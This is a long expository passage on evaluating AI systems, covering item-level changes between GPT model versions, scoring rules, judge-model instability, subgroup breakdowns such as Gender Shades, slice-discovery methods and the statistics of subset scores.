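Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran a stricter test on larger commercial models. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 items and gave each model every item 50 times, for 135,000 replies in total. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and the 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether models follow exact instructions. They kept all settings except the model the same, as a company would if it simply switched to the new version.

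An item counted as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed Fisher's exact test. For example, if the old version got an item right in 25 of 50 tries and the new version in 40 of 50, the success rate moved by 30 points. The test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the 65 correct answers were divided between the two versions at random, which here is less than 1%. With hundreds of items, some would pass by luck, so Xu and Wu adjusted the test with false-discovery control, which limited the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. Items whose whole 95% confidence interval for the change lay within 20 points of zero counted as practically unchanged, and the rest as undecided.

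These are the results for the two successive upgrades:

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in total (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Practically unchanged | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
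| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. A company that switched to GPT-5.5 because all three totals had risen would have got reliably worse results on 25 of the 300 IFBench prompts. The change in the total depends on how far each item's success rate moved, including shifts below the threshold, so it need not equal the share of better items minus the share of worse ones.

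Some changes also reversed at the next upgrade. On Omni-MATH, 23% of items changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15% differed reliably between GPT-5.4 and Sol.

To check for noise, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 results for each item, randomly assigned them to the two versions and reran the classification, 1,000 times in all. In at least 95% of these runs, no item was classified as reliably changed. Varying the 20-point minimum also made little difference. With that minimum, 12.0% to 24.0% of items had changed, depending on the benchmark and the upgrade. The range was 12.4% to 26.0% with a 10-point minimum and 10.4% to 21.7% with a 25-point minimum.

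The shares are too high to serve as a forecast for benchmarks in general, though, because Xu and Wu deliberately picked tests on which the models' results still varied. They rejected GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval because the models were almost always right or almost always wrong on most items. The study also covers only one company's models.

### What a single try misses

Most evaluations of an update are based on one try per item. Xu and Wu estimated the resulting error by drawing one of the 50 tries at random for each item and model, then comparing the apparent changes with the results from all 50. The table counts each item once for each of the three upgrades, including the direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol, so it has 2,700 cases.

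| Result from 50 tries | Cases | Single try: wrong to right | Single try: right to wrong | Single try: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably better | 255 | 120 | 8 | 127 |
| Reliably worse | 202 | 10 | 87 | 105 |
| Practically unchanged | 1,868 | 25 | 26 | 1,817 |
| Undecided | 375 | 66 | 54 | 255 |

The single tries showed 396 changes, of which 207 (52%) were reliable changes in the same direction. So the objection about noise holds for roughly half of the single-try changes. But single tries also missed 232 of the 457 reliable changes and showed another 18 in the wrong direction. For instance, if an item's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, a single try of each version will often be right both times, although four times as many users will now get a wrong answer.

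Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this problem, because the model then usually gives its most likely answer, which can stay the same while its probability shifts a great deal. Cacioli compared such single answers with the ten tries for the Llama pair. The single answers missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes they showed were not reliable.

Repeated runs improve the precision of the total much less. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and estimated that no number of repeats could narrow the confidence interval for a model's total by more than 23%. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems, which repeats do not change. According to Zhou, two or three runs are enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from the problems and how much from the runs,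 but judging individual items takes many more.

### Strict and loose scoring

The scoring rule can also change while the model's answers stay the same, or it can be sensitive to changes in the answers that few users would care about. IFBench, introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the second case. It tests 58 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and scores each reply in two ways. Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring also checks versions with some formatting or the first or last line automatically removed.

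Loose scoring comes from IFEval, an earlier benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. If a model has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks make it fail a plain text comparison. Loose scoring therefore removes the marks for bold and italics, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and the last line (often "Hope it helps."), separately and in every combination. With the original reply, this gives eight versions, and the model passes if any of them follows the instruction. This can be too generous, since a reply that exceeds a word limit may pass once its first line is removed. Zhou, Lu and colleagues therefore regard loose scoring as a complement to strict scoring.

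In Xu and Wu's study, the IFBench total fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, from 64.6% for GPT-5.5 to 60.7% for its upgrade, Sol. Under loose scoring it fell by only 0.04 points and stayed at about 69.7%. Out of 15,000 replies from each model, nearly the same number failed both checks (4,528 from GPT-5.5 and 4,534 from Sol), but 771 replies from GPT-5.5 and 1,352 from Sol failed only the strict check. Almost the whole decline came from extra formatting or an extra line at the beginning or end. A program that expects an exact format may fail because of the extra line, while a person would hardly notice it.

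The choice of rule can matter even more when a program has to find the answer in a longer text. Singh used a common test of math word problems that comes with two such programs. The strict one could not read answers with a dollar sign, such as "$18", and rejected 617 of 1,000 replies from a small Qwen model. Scoring the same replies with a more lenient program raised the accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

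### Verdicts from the same judge

A judge model's verdicts can also vary when the answers do not. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, studied this with Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares two answers to each of 500 difficult prompts. Yorke kept the answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini fixed and had GPT-4.1 judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4.1 mini received a score from 0 to 100 based on these verdicts, where 50 means the two models were judged equally good.

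Yorke first ran the same standard setup three times at temperature zero and got scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between any two of these runs, an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome, for example from a win to a tie. This share is called the test-retest disagreement. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the score.

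Yorke then changed the judge's instructions and ran each new setup twice. Some outcomes change between runs even with the same instructions, so Yorke subtracted the average test-retest disagreement of the old and new setups from the share of changed outcomes. The remainder, or excess, is the part that comes from the change in instructions.

| Change to the instructions | Change in score | Changed outcomes | Average test-retest disagreement | Excess (points) |
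|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as help with coding | +0.47 | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 |
| Put accuracy before other criteria | −0.49 | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 |
| Give only the verdict, without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 |

With the accuracy-first instructions, the score barely moved and more than a quarter of the outcomes changed, but three quarters of those changes would probably have occurred without new instructions. The coding description caused few changes beyond those expected without it, mainly on the mathematics prompts, for which it was wrong. By contrast, most of the changes when the judge was asked for the verdict alone were due to the new setup. The judge called ties on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%. This setup also dropped several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

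In an earlier experiment, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The score changed by only 0.18 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed, 19 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 repeated its own judgements. The study had no human judgements to compare the verdicts with, so it does not show which were right.

The test-retest disagreement is probably lower in most other evaluations, because Yorke compared two almost equally good models, and verdicts on close comparisons are the least stable. A rerun changed 43.4% of the exact ties but only about 5% of the clearest outcomes. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), four judges evaluated the same answers ten times at temperature zero on three benchmarks. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators therefore have to measure their own judge's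 test-retest disagreement before they can attribute changed verdicts to an update.

### A sharp fall on one quality

An average over several qualities can hide a change in one of them, even when no gains in the others offset it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had models hold conversations with a simulated user who needed emotional support. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, rated nine qualities from 1 to 10, including advice restraint, the ability to hold back advice when someone mainly wants to be heard. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the rating for advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17), while the average over all nine qualities fell by only 0.32.

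The overall score fell by only 0.32, mainly because it averages nine equally weighted qualities. A fall of 2.44 on one quality lowers the average by 0.27, which is most of the decline. Gains on other qualities, such as 0.56 for recalling what the user had said earlier, offset some smaller losses. A company choosing a model for counselling could easily dismiss the overall change, even though GPT-5 offered unsolicited advice nearly twice as often as GPT-4.1.

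GPT-5 still had the ability. When the researchers instructed it to reflect the user's feelings and give advice only on request, its rating rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's normal level. The size of these effects depends on the judge, though, and with two judge models from other companies the improvement was only 1.67 and 1.50 points. The judges' ratings also agreed only weakly with people's. On 64 real support conversations, their correlation with the participants' ratings was about 0.40, or only 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better.

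## Choosing which subsets to report

Huang and colleagues could see the fall in GPT-5's advice restraint because they chose to rate that quality separately. Evaluators make a similar choice when they group items into subsets, since a breakdown reveals a weakness only if one of the subsets roughly matches it. If the railway's assistant handles refunds badly, a table of scores by language may not reveal the problem, or may suggest the wrong cause.

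### Features that group items

Evaluators can group items by anything they can record about them. Common features are topic, language or dialect, difficulty, length, format and the people involved. For the railway's assistant, the subsets might look like this (invented):

| Feature | Possible subsets | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Refunds, timetables, lost property | A person or a language model sorts the questions |
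| Language or dialect | English, European Portuguese, Brazilian Portuguese | The writer of the question, or language-detection software |
| Difficulty | One rule to apply, several rules to combine | A count of the steps in the correct solution |
| Length | Up to 100 words, more than 100 words | A word count |
| Format | Typed question, pasted email, photograph of a ticket | The item itself |
| People | Questions from or about wheelchair users | The writer, or the text of the question |

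Scores can differ widely between topics. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a breakdown of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, in which the overall score was 54% and topic scores ranged from 27% to 74%.

Difficulty needs more care, because the label has to come from the item, not the model's results. If evaluators call an item hard because the model got it wrong, the model will fail the hard items by definition. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, avoided this by building difficulty into their questions. The model had to find a renewal code in a packet of linked tables, which took either one lookup or three. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 102 of the 160 questions correctly. Its error rate was 7.5% on the one-lookup questions and 65% on the three-lookup questions.

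Groups of people are the most complicated feature to break results down by, because people can write the prompt, be its subject, or appear in the output.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, studied how the way a prompt is written affects model scores. They used software to rewrite questions from six benchmarks in the style of English learners with eight different first languages, to add typing errors, or to do both. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered every version, and they generally lost more points when both changes were present than with either one alone. Because each question appeared in every version, differences in topic cannot explain the losses. The researchers also had people check samples of the rewritten prompts for changes to the task itself. They stress that the rewritten prompts do not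 represent real communities, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 serves, for instance, Japanese speakers.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, a 2026 study of side effects from fairness training, defines its subsets by attributes of the people described in the prompts, such as physical appearance and disability status, regardless of who wrote the prompts.

Suppose an evaluator studying the people shown in outputs asks an image generator for 100 pictures of "a train driver" and gets 96 men (an invented result). No single picture is wrong, so a breakdown by right and wrong answers would miss the pattern, and the evaluator has to count who appears. To test quality, the evaluator can instead request equal numbers of pictures of male and female train drivers and compare how many have faults such as distorted hands. The first 100 pictures are less suitable for this test because grouping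 them by the gender shown would compare 96 images with four.

A system can treat the same group differently in each role. An assistant might answer wheelchair users' questions well, write about them condescendingly, and leave them out of images unless asked to include them. Readers therefore learn little from "tested for disability" unless the evaluation report names the role.

### Gender Shades

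*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known evaluation to break down results by groups of people, tested classifiers rather than generative systems. It examined three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. The researchers called this binary view of gender reductionist but kept it because the programs offered no other labels.

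Gender Shades first checked whether existing image sets were suitable. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, contained 500 people, of whom 79.6% had lighter skin and only 4.4% (22 people) were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin and 7.4% were darker-skinned women. Many other sets had been collected with face-detection software, so they lacked faces that the software tended to miss.

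Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. These portraits are public, show known people and usually have permissive licences. The researchers chose Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin, because these countries' parliaments had a high share of women. Three annotators labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist gave the final skin type labels on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. Raters can easily be off by one level when judging from a photograph, so the researchers merged levels I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker".

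These are the shares of faces that each program misclassified:

| Group | Share of the set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

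The error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%, while the rate for lighter-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%. Separate tables for gender and skin type would have understated the problem, because IBM's program misclassified 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people, well below its rate for darker-skinned women. Testing on the older image sets would have hidden the problem further. If IBM's error rates for the four combinations of gender and skin type stayed the same on the mix of people in IJB-A, one of those older sets, its overall error rate would be about 5% instead of 12.1%.

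Image quality did not fully account for the gap. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and more uniform poses than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the result on the 437 South African portraits, which had comparable resolution, the most consistent lighting and pose, and both lighter and darker faces. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, while no rate for lighter-skinned men or women exceeded 1.6%. The researchers left open whether skin tone itself was the cause, because it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the programs' training data.

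According to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, by Barocas and colleagues, later work showed that the study had led the three companies to address the disparities.

### The choices behind a breakdown

Barocas and colleagues use face-analysis systems as an example to set out the decisions behind any comparison of groups. One is whether the evaluation is confirmatory or exploratory. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance and is meant to give conclusive evidence, so it must account for every factor that could affect performance. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible disparities and can suggest hypotheses to test later. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known breakdowns as exploratory, because confirmatory ones are hard to design. Gender Shades is probably exploratory by this standard, because it did not account for age, hairstyle or glasses,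 although it held pose and lighting roughly constant.

Evaluators must also decide which groups to compare. Race and gender are social categories that matter because people are disadvantaged on account of them, but they are hard to assign. Racial categories differ between countries, and guessing someone's gender or race from a photograph can be inaccurate and offensive. Skin tone and glasses are easier to observe, but a gap between skin tones does not establish a gap between races. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because racial labels are unstable and cover a wide range of skin tones. Evaluators can sometimes ask people which group they belong to, but the people in generated images do not exist, so a breakdown of those images can only report how the people in them look to raters.

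The next decision is whether to report features singly or in combination. Barocas and colleagues recommend both, for the reason visible in IBM's results. Liu and colleagues provide a way to describe how two features combine. For each model they subtract the loss from both changes together from the sum of the two separate losses:

δ = (loss from learner-style English + loss from typing errors) − loss from both

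If a model loses 3 points with learner-style English, 4 with typing errors and 10 with both (invented numbers), δ is −3 because the combined loss is 3 points larger than the sum of the separate losses. On multiple-choice and other closed questions, Liu and colleagues mostly found δ values near or above zero. On open-ended tasks, the values varied by model and scoring method. An evaluator therefore can't reliably infer a combined group's result from the results for its parts. However, subsets for combined groups contain fewer items, so their scores are less certain.

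Finally, groups may differ in ways unrelated to the feature of interest, and these confounders can affect their scores. NIST found that face-recognition systems failed to match photographs of Asian people more often than those of Black or white people. Its report noted that the cause might be the time between the two photographs in each pair.

### A language gap caused by topic

The railway's assistant scored 90% on its 300 English items and 58% on its 100 Portuguese ones, a gap of 32 points. Suppose the evaluators now also sort the items by topic (an invented continuation of the example):

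| Topic | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Timetables | 240 of 240 (100%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Refunds | 30 of 60 (50%) | 42 of 84 (50%) |
| All items | 270 of 300 (90%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

Within each topic, the assistant does equally well in both languages. The gap arises because 84% of the Portuguese items are about refunds, compared with 20% of the English ones. If the Portuguese items had the English mix of topics, the Portuguese score would be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. Training the assistant on more Portuguese text would probably not help, but improving how it handles refunds would help passengers in both languages.

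Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to deal with such factors, and each answers a different question here.

The evaluators can leave the mix as it is if it matches what passengers ask. The 32-point gap is then real for passengers, because Portuguese speakers do get worse answers on average. But the gap does not identify the cause, and it may be an accident of how the items were collected.

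Evaluators can hold the other factor constant, for instance by comparing the two languages on refund questions only. Both languages score 50% on those questions, so the gap disappears. This approach misses any gap that exists only under the conditions left out. For example, face-detection systems lose more accuracy on darker skin when the light is poor, so a test in good light would hide that disparity.

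Evaluators can also cover a range of values for both features and report every combination, as the table does. This is the most informative option and the best suited to a confirmatory evaluation, but every combination needs enough items, and there are only 16 Portuguese timetable questions. This approach fails if each value of one feature always occurs with the same value of the other. If every Portuguese item had been about refunds and every English one about timetables, no analysis of these results could have separated the effect of language from that of topic. The evaluators would have needed new items, ideally the same questions translated into both languages.

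With more than a few factors, a table of all combinations becomes unwieldy, so evaluators use statistical models that estimate the effect of each factor while adjusting for the others. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports such an analysis of software that classifies suspicious regions in mammograms. The software was more likely to miss abnormalities that appeared as architectural distortion, a disturbed tissue pattern, even after adjusting for race, age and breast density. Race had no significant association with missed abnormalities.

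### Subsets that nobody labelled

The evaluators could separate topic from language only because they had a label for topic. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when such labels are missing. Hidden stratification means that a dataset contains unrecognised subsets on which a model may perform differently. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and need different treatment.

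Their most striking case was a model that looks for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. The usual treatment is a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the test X-rays with a collapsed lung already showed one. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal and who most need the diagnosis.

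Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden subsets. In one, a specialist labels all the subsets that seem important in advance. This showed that a program that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones, but it relies on the specialist thinking of the right subsets. In another, a specialist reads through the model's mistakes and looks for patterns, which is how the researchers discovered the chest drains. The specialist has to spot the pattern, though, and a rare subset may produce too few mistakes to notice.

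In the third approach, an algorithm sorted the X-rays into clusters by the model's internal representation of them, and the researchers compared the clusters' error rates. Chest drains appeared in 84% of the X-rays in a cluster with few errors, but in only 17% of those in a cluster with many errors. The same method did not separate the known subsets in a set of bone X-rays, so finding no subsets this way does not prove that none exist. The problem persists in medicine, and *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, lists it among the main sources of error.

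### Searching for a language model's weak subsets

Computer scientists call the automated search for weak subsets slice discovery, a slice being a subset. Early methods relied on labels already in the data, according to *BehaviorBox* (2025), and so worked only if someone had recorded the right feature. Newer methods let language models write the labels. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, describe one that needs nothing but a benchmark's items and a model's score on each. It works as follows:

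1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each item requires, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills get similar lists.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups with similar skills, then divides each group again, and continues until every group contains a single item. At each step it chooses the number of groups that separates the items best. The result is a tree.
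4. Working upwards from the single items, a language model writes a description of each group that summarises the groups below it.
5. The program computes the score of the model under test for every group in the tree.
6. Starting at the top, the program tests whether a group's score is significantly below a threshold that the user has set. It reports the group as a weakness only if all the sufficiently large groups directly below it also fail to reach the threshold. Otherwise it moves down the tree, and it stops when a group becomes too small.

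The last step keeps the reported weakness specific. In an invented case based on an example from Zeng and colleagues, the threshold is 75% and a model gets 130 of 200 algebra items right, or 65%. It scores 80% on the 150 items about basic operations and 20% on the 50 about abstract algebra. The score for algebra as a whole is significantly below the threshold, but the score for basic operations is not, so the program goes one level down and reports abstract algebra.

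On MATH, the tree showed that GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that need trigonometry. Zeng and colleagues compared the method with two others on items that none had used in the search, and scores were lowest on the weaknesses it found. They also generated training examples for these weaknesses, and a small Llama model trained on them improved 2.5 times as much on MATH as one trained on general mathematics examples.

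A low score in the tree can also result from a problem with the scoring. Zeng and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a group of requests about sensitive communication in which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

Bohacek and colleagues take the subsets from inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of components, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The score for a concept is

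Σ (score on item i × activity of the concept on item i) / Σ (activity of the concept on item i)

If a concept has an activity of 0.8 on an item the model gets wrong and 0.2 on an item it gets right, the model's score on that concept is 0.2 / 1.0, or 20%. Each item counts towards many concepts to different degrees, so no one has to sort the items into separate subsets. The method also shows which concepts a benchmark leaves out. In ten benchmarks, the best-covered concepts included football in the English Premier League, and 314 concepts did not appear. The method can't find a weakness on a concept that the autoencoder has not learned.

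Other methods add new evidence to the existing items. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person checks whether selected items belong to a suspected subset, and the program refines the subset with each answer. *FailureAtlas* (2025) covers image generators. Software can write new prompts for them to isolate a suspected cause, so the search does not depend on a fixed set. *ProbeAgent* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. The program proposes an explanation for a failure, creates tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the context, and runs the same agent on them. Across 22 agent configurations and ten benchmarks, this produced 1,244 explained failures and 536 descriptions of failure patterns.

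Such a check matters because a search through many subsets will find some low scores by chance alone. Repantis and colleagues propose a procedure called JANUS for deciding which of the candidates to report:

1. Fix the list of features before looking at the errors, and split the items into two halves.
2. In one half, compare the error rates of items with and without each feature. Then shuffle the feature's labels at random among the items, which shows how large a difference chance can produce.
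3. Keep the features whose differences are large by that standard, and report them only if the other half shows a difference of at least ten points in the same direction.

In the test with linked tables, six features passed, but five of them probably reflected the same weakness because they all involved the three-lookup questions. On samples from two public benchmarks, no feature passed. One candidate had shown a difference of 36 points in the first half of the items but only 5 in the second. The samples had only 150 and 115 items, and the researchers calculate that the procedure would usually miss a real difference of 5 to 15 points, so a feature that does not pass may still matter.

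### Where the boundaries lie

Even with the right feature, the result depends on the boundaries between subsets. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem and have studied it since the 1930s. For example, illness rates can look different when the same cases are grouped by county, postcode or electoral district. The results change with the size of the areas (the scale effect) and when the borders move but the size stays the same (the zoning effect).

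Benchmarks have both effects. In the invented comparison of English and Swahili, splitting the English items into seven subjects changed which model had the higher subset-weighted average. Moving a single border can also change a finding. Suppose a model answers questions about 400 documents, with these results (invented):

| Length of document | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 pages | 100 | 92% |
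| 11–20 pages | 100 | 90% |
| 21–30 pages | 100 | 88% |
| 31–40 pages | 100 | 50% |

An evaluator comparing "short" with "long" documents has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off at 10 pages, the model scores 92% on short documents and 76% on long ones, a gap of 16 points. At 20 pages the scores are 91% and 69%, a gap of 22 points, and at 30 pages they are 90% and 50%, a gap of 40 points. The evaluator could truthfully report any of these, but the 10-page cut-off makes the weakness look mild and makes it seem to affect documents that the model handles well.

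Repantis and colleagues set their numerical cut-offs at the median, so that, for instance, half of the items counted as "long". This prevents evaluators from choosing the cut-off that gives the most dramatic or flattering result, but performance may not change at the median. In the example, the median is 20 pages, while the real drop in performance comes after 30.

Knowledge of the subject can suggest better boundaries. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) studied how AI assistants recommend brands in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*. They sorted 533 brands into five levels of prominence because their industry's four usual categories could not show specialist and regional firms separately. About half of the brands in the two lowest levels never came up in roughly 37,000 runs, compared with 12% of the mid-sized brands. Combining these three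 levels would have obscured the difference. The study comes from a marketing company with an interest in the finding, but its sorting method can still serve as an example.

Evaluators can also try several boundaries and report whether the conclusion holds for each. If they publish item-level data with the original page counts, not just the labels "short" and "long", readers can choose their own boundaries.

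### Too many possible subsets

One objection to reporting breakdowns is that the number of possible subsets has no natural limit. Ten yes-or-no features allow 59,048 subsets if each feature can be present, absent or ignored. The autoencoder that Bohacek and colleagues used for a Llama model has more than 45,000 concepts, and a judge model rated only 4.9% to 34.5% of them as relevant to any given benchmark. Any report can show only a few subsets, and a developer who has seen all the results can pick the ones that look best.

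The usual advice is to choose subsets based on the system's stated uses and risks, and to list them before seeing any results. The railway company knows that passengers will write in English and Portuguese, that a wrong refund costs someone money, and that a wrong answer about step-free access could leave a wheelchair user stranded. It would therefore report results for each language, for refunds in each language, and for questions about access. It has no similar reason to report results for questions that contain a semicolon. For medicine, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* similarly recommends marking relevant subsets, such as patient groups and types of scanner, in the test set itself. This also commits the evaluators to collecting enough cases for each subset.

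A list of subsets made in advance can include only those that evaluators foresee, and no such list had included chest drains. Evaluators can therefore also search for subsets on which the system does poorly, provided that they label the findings as exploratory and test them on new items before treating them as established. If the weakness is confirmed, the subset can go on the list for the next evaluation.

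The reply is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, because its stated uses may include almost anything. Its developer can still rank the risks and start with the subsets where a failure would do the most harm. But many uses will have no subset of their own, and choosing which to leave out means judging whose problems matter most.

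## How uncertain subset scores are

A breakdown divides the same items into smaller groups, so the scores become less certain as the number of subsets grows. A table of 20 subset scores will show apparent strengths and weaknesses even if the system is equally good at everything. Evaluators therefore need to know how much chance could have changed each score and how large a gap it could have produced between subsets.

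### The standard error of a score

Suppose that a system answers items of a certain kind correctly with probability p. One item then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The mean is p, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent items add up, so the number of correct answers among n items has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from p:

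SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With enough items, about 95% of measured scores lie within 1.96 standard errors of p. Evaluators don't know p, so they put the measured score in its place and report the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error and the number of items with every score. For a score of 80%, the formula gives:

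| Items | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 80% ± 2.5 |
| 200 | 2.83 | 80% ± 5.5 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 80% ± 7.8 |
| 50 | 5.66 | 80% ± 11.1 |
| 20 | 8.94 | 80% ± 17.5 |

The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. If a benchmark has 1,000 items in 20 equal subsets, the total score is accurate to within about 2.5 points, but each subset score only to within about 11.

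The railway's assistant scored 90% on 300 English items and 58% on 100 Portuguese ones. The intervals are 87% to 93% and 48% to 68%. For the gap between two subsets, the squared standard errors add up:

SE of the gap = √(1.7² + 4.9²) = 5.2 points

The gap is therefore 32 points, give or take 10. Chance could not plausibly explain it, but the mix of topics does.

The formula gives unreliable intervals for very small subsets. The assistant answered all 16 Portuguese questions about timetables correctly, so p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a system with a true accuracy of 83% would get 16 out of 16 about one time in 20. ANITA-8B's two correct answers out of 18 on one of the TERMITE databases give an interval from −3% to 26%, which includes impossible negative scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that these intervals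 suit benchmarks with thousands of items but are usually far too narrow on small, specialised ones. They recommend other methods, some of them Bayesian, for anything under a few hundred items.

The Wilson interval is an easy replacement. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, where the standard error is calculated from p instead of from the measured score. It gives 81% to 100% for the 16 timetable questions and 3% to 33% for ANITA's two out of 18.

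### Gaps that chance produces

Suppose that all 20 subsets of 50 items have a true accuracy of exactly 80%. Their measured scores will still be spread around 80% with a standard error of 5.66 points. The expected distance between the highest and the lowest of 20 values from a bell curve is 3.73 standard errors, so the expected gap is

3.73 × 5.66 ≈ 21 points

A typical table would show the best subset at about 90% and the worst at about 69%, and a reader would look for a reason. The gap would exceed 28 points about one time in 20. It also grows with the number of subsets. With 50 items in each, chance produces an average gap of 6 points between two subsets, 17 points between the best and worst of ten, and 28 points between the best and worst of a hundred.

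Chance can produce gaps as large as some found in real breakdowns. On TERMITE, Llama 3.1 70B's best and worst databases were 47.7 points apart. With about 20 questions per database and an overall score of 45.6%, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 34 points, and a gap of at least 47.7 points 5% to 10% of the time. The databases may well differ in difficulty, but the gap is weak evidence that they do.

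Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how much a system's performance varies between groups, including the difference and the ratio between the best and worst scores. In their simulations, all six overstated the true variation. If a company compared its system's results across, say, 15 age groups and 40 language groups, language could therefore appear to matter more than age only because its groups are smaller and more numerous.

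Their correction uses the variance of the measured scores. This has two sources, the true differences between subsets and the noise in each score, so subtracting the noise leaves an estimate of the true spread t:

t² = variance of the subset scores − average of their squared standard errors

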